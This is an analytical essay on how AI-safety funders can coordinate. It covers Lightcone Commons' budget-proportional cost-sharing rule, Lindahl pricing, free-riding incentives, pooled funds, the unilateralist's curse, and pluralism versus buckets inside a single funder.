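Negotiating a separate trade for each of several hundred projects would take far too long. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026, instead applies one cost-sharing rule to every project in a funding round. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, runs the platform. The platform's website describes a version of the giver's dilemma in which charitable funders want to be last, so that they have more left for the things only they care about, whereas investors want to be first into a good company because they get more equity per dollar.

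Oliver Habryka (2026) explains the rule in *Lightcone Commons*. Each funder enters a funding order describing how it would spend its money, from the first dollar to the last. For example, a funder might support project Alpha until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar for project Beta, then support both until another dollar for either is only as good as a dollar for project Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can also include evaluators, who rank projects on funders' behalf. Money assigned to an evaluator is spent according to that evaluator's ranking.

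When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets in the round. Suppose a larger funder has $2 million and wants a project to get $100,000, while a smaller funder has $1 million and wants it to get $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the other $50,000 alone:

| | Larger funder | Smaller funder | Project receives |
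|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,700 | $33,300 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,700 | $83,300 | $150,000 |

The smaller funder pays more because it wants more. Both funders still spend less than if each had paid alone for what it wanted, and they can use the savings to fund projects further down their own lists. Habryka therefore tells evaluators to rank many more projects than their budgets would cover.

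The rule doesn't stop funging. If a third funder with $1 million joins and also wants the project to get $100,000, it pays $25,000 of the shared part. The larger funder then pays $16,700 less and the smaller one $8,300 less, so the project still gets $150,000 and the offset fraction is 1. This holds at least until the savings let the other two fund enough of their lists that they want this project to get more. Under the rule, the freed money goes to those two funders in proportion to their budgets, instead of to whichever of them waited longest.

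Habryka has a related solution for projects that can't wait for the next round. A funder can give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into that person's budget. The person therefore bears the cost mainly when no other funder wants the project.

### Approval and the first round

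Funders commit nothing until the end of a round, when they see where their money would go. If one changes its budget or its order, the others can respond, and the round closes only once every funder has approved its own final list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose process Lightcone adapted, similarly let funders adjust their final amounts in an earlier round. If funders at Lightcone kept responding to each other's changes without settling, Habryka would broker a compromise or remove a funder, though he considers this very unlikely. After approval, funders have two months to send the money, and Lightcone permanently bars anyone who doesn't. This penalty gives funders a reason not to cheat as A did above.

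Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share the cost of projects they all support, without having to agree about anything else. But when a funder pays its share of a joint project, it frees the other funders' money for other grants, some of which it may think are harmful. It can't veto those grants, so to stop them, it would have to persuade the other funders or offer them something in return.

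At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Jaan Tallinn had tentatively offered $10 million if other funders together gave another $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz had tentatively offered about $5 million, rising to $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. The other sums on Habryka's list totaled about $9.3 million or more, so Tallinn's condition would be met with Moskovitz's money but could narrowly fail without it. If the total was exactly $9.3 million, Moskovitz's $5 million would have made the difference between Tallinn giving $10 million and giving nothing, which implies an offset fraction of −2. Moskovitz would have had no such leverage if either of two anonymous donors had given slightly more, or if Tallinn would otherwise have spent the $10 million on similar projects elsewhere. Funders have since settled the first round's grants, according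 to Lightcone Commons.

### Deciding how much a shared project gets

Suppose that A and B, in the three-area example, each bring their $50 million to a round that uses the cost-sharing rule, and each ranks projects as though it were the only funder, as Habryka asks evaluators to do. A wants equal totals for X and Z, so it ranks projects in an order that raises both together. A pays the full cost of X but only half the cost of Z, so it can afford to bring both to $33.3 million. B does the same with Y and Z. Z therefore gets $33.3 million, the same amount it would get if A and B never spoke to each other.

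The result changes if both funders account for the discount. Each dollar for Z costs A only 50 cents, while a dollar for X still costs a dollar. A then wants Z to get twice as much as X, and its $50 million is enough to provide $25 million for X and $50 million for Z. B reasons the same way about Y, and Z reaches the $50 million that both prefer.

But they have to change their orders together. If A alone raises its limit for Z to $50 million, B still shares only the first $33.3 million, and A pays the full price for the rest. A would then spend $33.3 million on Z and have only $16.7 million left for X, leaving it 13% worse off. Funders can raise their limits together at the approval stage, because the platform shows them how they would split each bill, but an evaluator who follows Habryka's instructions will not notice this opportunity.

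Economists call this kind of discount Lindahl pricing, after Erik Lindahl, who proposed it in 1919. Each funder gets its own price for a dollar of funding in each area. The funders' prices for an area must add up to a dollar to cover the cost, and at these prices every funder must want the same totals. In the example, A pays the full dollar for X, B pays the full dollar for Y, and each pays 50 cents for Z. Each funder weighs only its own benefit against its own price, but its price for Z is lower because the other funder also benefits. In their smaller version of the example, Brandt and colleagues confirm that the Lindahl totals are the ones both donors prefer to what they reach separately.

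Shares based on budgets are the correct Lindahl prices here only because A and B care equally about Z. Suppose B instead cares three times as much about Y as about Z. If they act separately, B now leaves Z entirely to A. The table compares this outcome with three ways of cooperating, and gives each funder's gain or loss as an equivalent change in funding for the areas it values.

| Arrangement | X | Y | Z | A's gain | B's gain |
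|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting separately | $25.0 million | $50.0 million | $25.0 million | – | – |
| A trade in which each moves $3.1 million to Z | $21.9 million | $46.9 million | $31.3 million | 5% | 1% |
| Equal shares, with both counting the discount | $31.3 million | $37.5 million | $31.3 million | 25% | −15% |
| Lindahl prices | $25.0 million | $37.5 million | $37.5 million | 22% | −11% |

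With equal shares, B wants only $25 million in Z even at half price, so A pays for the last $6.3 million alone. Lindahl prices would charge A 67 cents per dollar and B 33 cents, and Z would get more than with equal shares. But B is worse off under either arrangement than if it leaves Z to A. A bilateral trade starts from what the funders would do anyway, so B can refuse any terms that leave it worse off, which it can't do under a fixed formula for fair shares. The trade benefits both funders but moves much less money to Z than Lindahl prices would.

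### Hiding an interest and giving outside the round

B can avoid paying its share by leaving Z off its funding order. A then funds Z alone, B puts everything into Y, and the totals return to those in the first row of the table. B gains 17% and A loses 20% compared with what they would get if B entered an honest order under equal shares.

In the original example, where both funders care equally about Z, a funder gains by hiding its interest in Z only if both rank projects without counting the discount. In that case, an honest funder does no better than it would without an agreement, and it can gain 6% by hiding its interest. If both count the discount, A does equally well whether it is honest or hides its interest. Counting the discount therefore brings the shared priority more funding and reduces the incentive to understate an interest in it.

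Lightcone makes it easier to notice when a funder hides its interest in a project. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see evaluators' funding orders, and evaluators can explain and debate their rankings. A funder that has praised a training programme for years and then omits it will be expected to explain why. But it could claim that it has found something better, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. Funders who hold rival models of AI risk may find such a claim especially hard to judge, because each already considers many of the other's priorities mistaken.

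A funder can also lower its share without hiding anything. Suppose the larger funder in the $150,000 example plans to spend $1 million of its $2 million on a project that nobody else wants. If it makes that grant privately, its budget in the round falls to $1 million. It then pays half of the first $100,000 instead of two-thirds, which saves it $16,700 at the smaller funder's expense. It also avoids Lightcone's 5% fee on the private grant, worth another $50,000, although the fee pays for evaluation and administration that it might have to arrange itself. (Lightcone charges lower fees to funders who give large amounts.)

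Every funder would therefore like to bring shared projects to the round and keep its unusual grants outside. If they all did this, their budgets in the round would reflect their spending on shared projects rather than their total giving. That might be fairer, but the shares would then depend on which grants each funder chose to bring.

Moskovitz's tentative offer raises the same question, though with no suggestion of gaming. If costs were split in proportion to Tallinn's $10 million and Moskovitz's $5 million, Tallinn would pay $2 for every $1 from Moskovitz on a project they both wanted. But Moskovitz's foundation also supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving's much larger AI safety programme, so a rule based on all their AI safety giving would probably have Moskovitz pay the larger share. That rule would also require funders to agree on what counts as AI safety and to disclose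 grants they may prefer to keep private.

An agreement also doesn't bind funders who stay out. If an outside foundation cuts its grant to a group because the group did well in the round, the participants' money still displaces the foundation's. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, funders may publish their grants, and evaluators may publish their orders and how much of each recommendation they could fill. Publication helps outsiders find gaps, but it also helps them avoid paying for what the round has already covered.

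According to the same page, a group can submit several applications, which different funders can support separately. A research group with both theoretical and experimental projects could apply separately for each, to avoid asking A to share the cost of Y. The group might still move its unrestricted money from one project to the other afterwards, so separate applications help most when the projects have separate staff or depend on grants the group couldn't replace.

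### Donors who judge by their worst-funded charity

Understating an interest pays in these examples because more money for X can make up for less money for Z. Brandt and colleagues study donors for whom this isn't true. Each donor has a target ratio between the charities it supports, and its satisfaction depends only on whichever is furthest behind. In symbols, donor *i*'s satisfaction is

*u<sub>i</sub>* = the smallest value of *δ*(*x*) / *v<sub>i,x</sub>* among the charities *i* supports

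where *δ*(*x*) is the total that charity *x* receives from everyone and *v<sub>i,x</sub>* is the weight that donor *i* gives it. Suppose a donor wants twice as much for theory as for training, and they have $30 million and $20 million. Its satisfaction is the smaller of 30/2 and 20/1, which is 15. Another dollar for training would do nothing for this donor, because theory is the one that is behind.

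Economists call these Leontief preferences. They suit a funder that judges its hedge by the worst case, assuming that only the work favoured by the true model of AI risk helps. Such a funder gains nothing from extra funding for Y while X is behind. A funder that weights each model by its credence in that model, as A has done so far, will accept a shortfall in X for a large enough gain in Y.

With Leontief preferences, the unique equilibrium totals maximise the product of the donors' satisfactions, each raised to the power of that donor's contribution. A coordinator could therefore use a computer to find these totals in practice, then tell each donor where to give.

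These totals are Pareto optimal. In equilibrium, a donor gives only to the charities that are furthest behind by its own measure, because otherwise it could do better by moving money to them. Every charity that receives money is therefore furthest behind for at least one donor. Any other division of the same money takes some from one of these charities, which leaves at least one donor worse off. In the three-area example, moving from $33.3 million each to $25 million, $50 million and $25 million would cut A's satisfaction from 33.3 to 25, because X would now be behind. The paper also proves that the equilibrium totals are the Lindahl totals, so donors with these preferences lose nothing by ignoring the discount.

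According to the paper, if a coordinator collects everyone's preferences and recommends the equilibrium, no donor or group of donors can gain by misreporting what they value or by contributing less. If A claims to care only about X, for instance, X gets $50 million and Z gets $25 million, and A's satisfaction falls from 33.3 to 25. With logarithmic preferences, the same lie would leave A better off.

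Two further results would be useful to funders who give every year. When a donor contributes more, no charity's total falls, so the coordinator never has to take back money it has already allocated. The donor also always gains. If its extra money increases the combined budget by 10%, its satisfaction rises by at least 10%.

All this depends heavily on the donors' preferences. In one of the paper's examples, ten donors have $30 each. Each wants a charity for a common disease to receive twice as much as a charity for a rare disease, and each favors a different rare disease. If they all split their own money two to one, the common-disease charity gets $200 and each rare-disease charity gets $10. In the equilibrium, the common-disease charity gets $50 and each of the others gets $25, which is the ratio every donor wanted. With Leontief preferences, each donor's satisfaction rises from 10 to 25.

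With logarithmic preferences and the same weights, the equilibrium totals are also $50 and $25, but the donors should much prefer the uncoordinated totals of $200 and $10. Those are as good to them as an 86% increase on the equilibrium amounts, because so many of them benefit from the common-disease charity. A coordinator who misjudged the donors' kind of preferences could therefore make all ten worse off.

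Honest reporting is harder to secure when donors care only about the total going to charities they approve of, without diminishing returns. In the earlier example with $900 and $100 donors who have one charity in common, the only Pareto optimal plan then gives all $1,000 to that charity and nothing to the other three. In earlier work, Brandl and others proved that, for donors like these, no rule can always be Pareto optimal and safe from misreporting while also funding at least one charity that each donor individually approves of.

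Even among Leontief donors, Lightcone's rule doesn't guarantee honesty. In the earlier case where B wants three times as much in Y as in Z, B gives Z nothing in equilibrium, because A already funds Z and Y is further behind by B's measure. Under Lightcone's rule, if both rank projects as though each were the only funder, B pays about $7.1 million towards Z. B could avoid this by leaving Z off its order, which would raise its satisfaction from 14.3 to 16.7. Under the paper's method, a donor never has to pay for something that others would have funded well enough for that donor's purposes. Many people would call that free-riding, and Lightcone's rule is partly meant to prevent it, but in doing so the rule gives B a reason to lie about its preferences.

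The paper also assumes that donors have already set their money aside for the charities in question. Its results don't apply to a coordinator whose funders can make some of their grants privately or spend the money on another cause.

### Pooled funds

Funders can also combine their money in a joint programme. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project, a fund backed by a coalition. The fund had reached £27 million by the time it chose its first grantees, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Humanity AI, an initiative led by ten philanthropies, offers $10 million for community-led work on AI in the United States through its *Open Call for Proposals*.

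In a fully pooled fund, funders give their money to a single manager, who decides how to spend it. A manager who gave equal weight to A's and B's values would split their $100 million into $25 million for X, $25 million for Y and $50 million for Z. Nobody would have to work out a discount or watch for cheating, because the manager would count both funders' benefits from Z directly.

But A would have to trust the manager to stay neutral between X and Y. If the manager gives Z $50 million and X less than $22.2 million, A is worse off than if it had never joined, so a tilt of $2.8 million towards Y cancels A's whole gain from cooperating. Managers have their own views about AI risk, and a tilt this small could come from an honest judgement about which applications were better. A couldn't move its money back to X, and if new evidence changed its credences, it would have to wait until its next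 contribution to act on them.

Contributors to a pooled fund also give up their say in later negotiations. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, two pooled funds, each planned to contribute about $2 million to Lightcone's first round. Their managers could agree to share costs with Tallinn or Moskovitz, but a donor to either fund would have had no separate say in the final approval. An individual who gives $1,000 may be glad to leave this to the managers, but a foundation with its own staff and strong views about X would be giving up much more.

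Some arrangements let a funder keep partial control. Ought, a nonprofit, sponsors a separate Epistemics Fund on Lightcone's platform. Applicants to this fund will also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. A sponsor can run a programme under its own name while other funders consider the same projects.

A and B could also pool only the money for Z and keep control of the rest. The pool increases Z's funding only if each contributes more than the $16.7 million it would have given Z separately. If each contributes $10 million, each will cut its separate gift to $6.7 million, and Z will still get $33.3 million. If each contributes $20 million, Z gets $40 million, X and Y get $30 million each, and both funders are about 4% better off than if they had acted separately. Once the money is in the pool, neither can gain by cheating, because each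 already prefers to spend its remaining $30 million on its own favourite.

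## Many independent funders compared with buckets inside one funder

Separate funders who agree to share costs gain some of the advantages of a single budget. One large funder with a bucket for each rival model of AI risk would have all of those advantages from the start. The alternative is pluralism, in which many independent funders each back the model they believe in. Supporters of pluralism argue that independent funders make different mistakes, that a grantee needs only one of them to say yes, that no single funder can cut off funding for an area, and that committed believers search harder for good projects than staff assigned to a view.

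### One yes out of five

Suppose any one funder has a 30% chance of recognising that an odd project is good. If a single funder holds all the money, the project has a 30% chance of a grant. If five funders judge it independently and any of them can afford it, the chance that all five turn it down is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the project has about an 83% chance of a grant.

Funders also miss projects because they never hear about them. In a 2023 post by EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that EA Funds had backed projects Open Philanthropy hadn't come across, and that these often seemed valuable. Zabel wanted to encourage other grantmakers partly to guard against Open Philanthropy's blind spots.

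Funders in a small field aren't fully independent, because they read the same papers, consult the same experts and hear about one another's decisions. If all five follow one adviser half the time, and that adviser is no better at spotting odd projects than they are, the project's chance falls from 83% to 57%. That is still nearly twice the chance with a single funder, so partial independence is worth having, but counting funders overstates how many separate judgements a project gets.

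Funging weakens the second claim too. If each funder that recognises the project leaves it to someone else half the time, each has a 15% chance of paying, and the project's chance of being funded falls to 56%.

The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives some idea of how often projects are funded on the advice of a single group. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups to advise Jaan Tallinn. About a third of the recommendations on the published list drew on only one group. For example, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance got $400,000 on the advice of the main group alone, and The Future Society got $336,000 on the advice of a group concerned with freedom. The one-third share probably exaggerates the disagreement between groups, because a group may have recommended nothing for a project that it expected another group to support.

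### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful projects also need only one yes. If each of five funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, at least one will approve it 41% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. With *N* agents who each have a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

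*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Everyone in the model wants what is best for all and makes random errors in both directions, with no bias towards action, but the most optimistic person decides. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

The reverse of the curse occurs when any one person can stop a project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If five people must all agree to a good project and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, it goes ahead only 33% of the time. A foundation can create this problem if its lawyers, its press office and the managers of its other buckets can each block a grant.

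Between these extremes, funders could require a set number of approvals. The table uses the same probabilities as before, 30% for the good project and 10% for the harmful one, and assumes that the five funders judge independently.

| Who has to approve | Good but odd project goes ahead | Harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder that holds all the money | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 83% | 41% |
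| Any two of five | 47% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 1% |

Requiring two approvals out of five is better than a single funder in both columns. Whether it is better than requiring one approval depends on how much damage the harmful projects do. If good and harmful projects are equally common, one approval is better when a harmful project does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. Three approvals become better than two when that ratio passes about 4. A theoretical research project that fails mostly wastes money, so one approval should be enough. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could do far more harm than a typical grant does good, so a stricter rule makes sense.

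A project's cost sometimes imposes such a rule without anyone planning it. If no funder will pay more than half of the budget, the project needs two approvals.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, adjust their own estimates to account for others' disagreement, or keep their opinions but let the group decide ("comply in action, defy in thought").

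The correction can be large. Suppose odd projects are as likely to be harmful as good. A funder that likes one should be 75% confident that it is good, because funders approve good ones three times as often as harmful ones. If the funder then learns that four equally competent funders examined and rejected the project, its confidence should fall to about 52%. It can make a similar correction without hearing from the others. In the paper's model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. Each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1.

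In practice, a rejection from another funder often contains much less information than this. The other funder may have run out of money, favoured a different model of AI risk, or expected someone else to pay. If none of the four looked for possible harm, the fifth funder has learned little about it and should stay close to 75%. So a funder should ask the others why they declined before making an unusual grant.

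Letting the group decide can mean following existing laws and customs, or holding a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists who could have gone ahead with recombinant DNA research agreed to pause it, and they drew up shared safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year. A majority vote does nearly as well as perfect knowledge in the paper's model, which assumes that people are as likely to overrate a project as to underrate it, so most recognise a good one. But most people underrate an odd project, and in the table above, a majority vote approves it only 16% of the time.

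Voting is even less suitable for choosing between rival models of AI risk. If three of five funders expect current methods to be enough, a vote on what is worth funding could end all spending on theoretical research (X), and having several funders would have achieved nothing. Funders could defer to one another about harm while each decides for itself what is useful, but this is hard when their models differ on what counts as harm, as they do over MIRI's off switch. One funder might pay for a campaign to halt AI development while another pays to oppose it, and each would call the other's grant harmful. Bostrom and colleagues mention this kind of costly tug-of-war as a possible result of unilateral action.

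Bostrom and colleagues also concede that their principle doesn't obviously pass a historical test. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have helped in the past only because other pressures to conform were too strong. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, argues against the view that the curse affects any group of agents, however rational.

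For AI safety grants, the curse seems a good reason for funders to talk to each other about a minority of risky projects. It does little to justify putting all the money under one owner, because a single owner in the example has a 10% chance of approving the harmful project and a 70% chance of missing the good one.

### When an owner changes its mind

A funder can leave an area because of new evidence, a scandal or a change of interests. If it was the only funder there, the area loses all its funding, as grantees found when Good Ventures stopped supporting their field.

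Oliver Habryka described a smaller case in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets selected people make quick "speculation grants" between its annual rounds. According to Habryka, the fund's managers stopped all such grants to advocacy organisations, which affected about 25 groups that had been told to expect money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He was planning a rival platform, which became Lightcone Commons, and said the decision had pushed him to build it.

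Pluralism reduces an area's risk of losing all its funding, but doesn't increase the amount it can expect. Suppose every owner has a 5% chance each year of leaving. Over ten years, a single owner who pays for everything has a 40% chance of leaving the area with nothing. If five owners each pay a fifth and decide independently, the area still keeps 60% of its money on average, but its chance of losing everything is only about 1%. This matters because a research group can usually survive a budget cut more easily than a year without any money. The protection disappears if one event, such as a scandal that discredits AI safety as a whole, causes all five to leave.

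Funging adds to the protection because other funders, who can undo one funder's hedge by giving less when it gives more, can also fill the gap when it cuts back. If the offset fraction is 0.4 in both directions, they replace 40 cents of every dollar that a departing funder withdraws. This requires money and staff who know the area, so it helps if several funders already support it.

### How scientists divide up a field

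Pluralism requires some funders to back each model even when most of the evidence favours one of them. Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem among researchers. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees that the first is more promising. Each chemist sensibly chooses the first, so nobody tries the second, and if only the second works they never find the structure.

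In one version of Kitcher's model, *n* people working on a method have a chance *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kn*</sup>) of success, where *p* is the method's chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. At most one method can succeed. The best number of people for the first method is then

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

where *N* is the size of the community. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *k* is 0.05. If all of them use the first method, they have about a 50% chance of success. The best division is 55 to 45, which raises the chance to 74%.

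Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive. With the same numbers, they stop switching when 66 people use the first method and 34 use the second. The community's chance of success is then 73%, almost as high as under the best plan, although no chemist hedges and nobody coordinates them. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by Michael Strevens, similarly explains the custom of giving credit to whoever makes a discovery first as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

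Kitcher's model of rival theories fits the problem of rival models of AI risk even more closely. Suppose every scientist gives one theory a 60% chance of being true and the other 40%, and each wants to be remembered as an early champion of the true one. If neither theory needs too many people, 60% of the scientists end up working on the first theory and 40% on the second. Funders with the same motive and equal budgets would split their combined money among the models in proportion to their shared credences, which is the same split that the logarithmic formula gives for one funder.

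However, funders may have little reason to expect such a prize. After an AI catastrophe there may be nobody left to credit the funder that foresaw it, and if no catastrophe happens, people may never learn which grants prevented it. A field of funders therefore probably depends more on conviction than on the hope of credit to keep an unpopular area funded.

Kitcher thinks conviction can also help. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected continental drift because no known force seemed strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than everyone giving up, even if those few were being unreasonable.

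In later models of scientists who share their results, a run of misleading results can persuade everyone to abandon the better option, after which nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. For example, an influential 1954 study convinced doctors that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and decades passed before researchers showed that bacteria cause most ulcers. In these models, communities whose members communicate less, or hold more extreme beliefs, are more likely to test both options for long enough. But if members communicate too little and also hold beliefs that are too extreme, they never agree, and some go on testing the worse option indefinitely. A field therefore benefits from keeping a diversity of approaches until the evidence is good enough to choose between them.

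A rich donor with a strong conviction may never stop funding work based on a failed model, because nobody else can redirect the money. A single funder with several buckets can close one when its model fails, but it can also close one too early. Limiting communication between funders could keep the field diverse, but they would lose information they need to find gaps and spot harmful projects.

Kitcher also found a case in which independent choices fail. Suppose a method is useless until many people work on it. If everyone is on the other method, no individual gains by leaving, even when the community would do better with both. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. A single large funder can do the same for a new research area. Resolution's founders wanted $100–150 million to begin with, and a donor with $5 million couldn't have started work on that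 scale alone. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good division of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

### Believers and assigned staff

A funder who believes X matters has a strong reason to look for projects that others overlook, and may already know the people who could run them. A programme officer who thinks X has a 10% chance of mattering might run a bucket for it conscientiously without looking as hard.

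Habryka told Chen that grantmaking is "deeply harmed" as a specialised job because grantmakers don't get to experience the work themselves. He thinks Coefficient Giving used to avoid the worst of this because many of its grantmakers also did research and published their ideas, but that it no longer does.

But a foundation can hire a believer, or someone who still does research, to run a bucket. The supply of good people may limit grantmaking more than the kind of organisation that employs them. EA Funds reported in 2023 that it had struggled to hire fund managers, and understood that Open Philanthropy and other grantmakers had the same difficulty. Believers can also be too generous to weak projects built on their own assumptions. It seems plausible that believers search harder, but nobody has compared the two kinds of grantmaker on the same set of applications.

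### What buckets do better

Under pluralism, the division of the field depends on which donors happen to be rich. Suppose the best reading of the evidence gives the two models equal credence, but donors who favour X have only $20 million of the field's $100 million, and the rest goes to experimental research (Y). By the logarithmic values used earlier, this split is only as good as $80 million divided evenly. A single funder who gave the two models equal credence would put $50 million into each.

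The owner's credence might be far from one half, though. Suppose five equally rich funders have credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the very-hard-alignment model. If they respond to one another, the funder with the middle credence decides the split, as in the earlier three-funder example, and the field ends at 50/50. If one of the five, chosen at random, owned all the money, there would be a 40% chance of a field divided 90/10 one way or the other. Having several independent funders therefore protects the field from an owner with extreme views, but it leaves the split dependent on how wealth happens to be distributed among them, which buckets inside one funder avoid.

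Buckets can also trade over time. In 2018, Open Philanthropy suggested treating its worldviews as separate agents that could make deals. In its example, buckets concerned with the long-term future would get more than their original share if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within a century seemed above some level, and the other buckets would get more if it seemed below another level.

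Buckets for rival models of AI risk could use the same device. Suppose the buckets for X and Y have $50 million each, and each spends half now and holds the rest until research shows which model is right. If the bucket for the right model then gets both reserves, it has $75 million to spend in total instead of $50 million. The other bucket gives up money only if its own work wouldn't have helped. Independent funders could also make this bet, but they would have to agree in advance on what counts as proof and trust each other to pay years later. A single owner can enforce the deal by moving the money. In either case, the evidence has to arrive early enough for the winner to spend the reserves.

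A single owner can also fund a shared priority in full because it counts the benefit to both buckets, as the manager of a pooled fund does.

One funder needs to vet each applicant only once. If five funders examine the same 200 applications, they do 1,000 assessments, and applicants may need to fill in five sets of forms. Some of this duplication happens even inside one process. Habryka complained to Chen that the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants every recommender to read every application, including those outside their expertise. But the odd project had an 83% chance because five funders assessed it separately. Funders could share factual work, such as checking budgets and references, and still judge each project's value separately.

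### What buckets leave connected

One owner still controls all the buckets inside a single funder. Under Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan, staff would write down how they would divide the money and discuss their differences, but the funders behind Good Ventures would make the final decision. The organisation expected to keep budgets fairly stable, stay in a cause long enough to have an impact, and make large cuts gradually over several years. Grantees could plan around these expectations but had no way to enforce them.

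Buckets often share staff, and those staff may share blind spots. A research director who advises both buckets X and Y can rule out an unusual project for both, so only one person has judged it.

Buckets inside one funder also share a reputation. In 2018, Open Philanthropy worried that if it put nearly everything into animal welfare, its wider hopes for philanthropy would depend on how that one cause fared. Having several buckets weakens this dependence, but a grant from one can still cause trouble for the others. If a foundation's X bucket paid for a campaign to shut down AI companies, those companies might refuse to work with researchers paid from its Y bucket. To avoid this, the foundation might turn down the campaign even if it was the best use of X's money. An independent funder with no projects at AI companies wouldn't have this problem.

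Bucket managers can also funge against each other. If the managers of X and Y both value the training programme, each may leave it to the other. Habryka described the same temptation among recommenders, who may avoid ranking an organisation highly because they expect someone else to recommend it. His solution is for the owner of the money to decide last and check whether anyone is gaming the process. An owner of buckets could do this too, or give shared priorities their own budget. If it gives each manager a fixed sum and doesn't oversee them, the managers will behave like separate funders.

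### Independent judgement and independent money

Pluralism combines independence of judgement, which means that different people decide which projects are good, with independence of money, which means that no single owner can withdraw it all. Independent judgement is enough for funders to make different mistakes. Protection against an owner's change of mind requires independent money. Mixed arrangements often provide one without the other:

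| Arrangement | Who judges projects | Who can withdraw the money |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets inside one foundation | The foundation's staff | One owner |
| Tallinn's 2025 round | Twelve recommenders | One owner |
| Several foundations that follow one adviser | One adviser | Several owners |
| Several foundations with their own staff | Several teams | Several owners |

Regranting is the most common way to get independent judgement on how to spend one person's money. The funder gives other people a budget to grant from or a say in which grants to make. In Tallinn's 2025 round, the recommenders estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn specified how much he wanted to rely on each recommender. The group concerned with freedom directed about $14 million, though the fund had expected $2–4 million, and a group concerned with fairness directed $1.8 million.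 The amount of money behind each view therefore depended partly on how much Tallinn trusted the people who held it.

The people who make speculation grants have more freedom, because they can act between rounds. By the time the fund announced its 2025 recommendations, it had already paid out over $6 million of the total this way. But the owner or its managers can stop delegating judgement at any time, as the halt to advocacy grants shows.

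Regranting could nevertheless increase the number of independent funders. Habryka argues that rich people find it hard to start giving because they first need someone they trust with most of their fortune. A platform such as Lightcone Commons requires much less trust because they see the proposed grants before committing any money. People who would otherwise have given nothing may then become funders, though they add less independent judgement if they all rely on the same few recommenders.

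### The 2023 match for EA Funds

Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match for EA Funds was meant to separate the two organisations' judgement and money. Before the change, Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of the budgets of the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy. Zabel supervised them there and sat on the board of EA Funds' parent organisation.

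After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted a clearly independent grantmaker. The chairs agreed to step down, and EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. It hoped the change would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and make small projects less reliant on a single funder. It also wanted to be free to support work that it found highly promising but Open Philanthropy did not.

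Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a two-for-one match, which would run for six months and pay up to $3.5 million per fund. EA Funds expected the Long-Term Future Fund to raise about $120,000 a month from the public, which the match would increase to $360,000. EA Funds thought the fund could use $1 million a month well. Open Philanthropy would still provide two-thirds of the matched money, but outside donors would decide how much of it each fund received.

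Zabel said what would probably happen to the money otherwise. Open Philanthropy would use it for other grants in the same long-term portfolio. A donor could therefore apply the earlier formula with an *f* of −2:

value of a donated dollar = 3 × value at the fund − 2 × value of Open Philanthropy's other grants

Suppose a donor thinks that a dollar at the Long-Term Future Fund does 10 units of good. If Open Philanthropy's other grants do 8 units per dollar, the donated dollar is worth 14 units. If they do 12, it is worth only 6, and if they do more than 15, the gift does harm overall by the donor's own estimate. The match makes a gift more valuable only for donors who think the fund is better than Open Philanthropy's other grants, so it gave extra weight to people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about this. Zabel said the match was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open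 Philanthropy, and warned donors against reading it as a strong endorsement of the funds.

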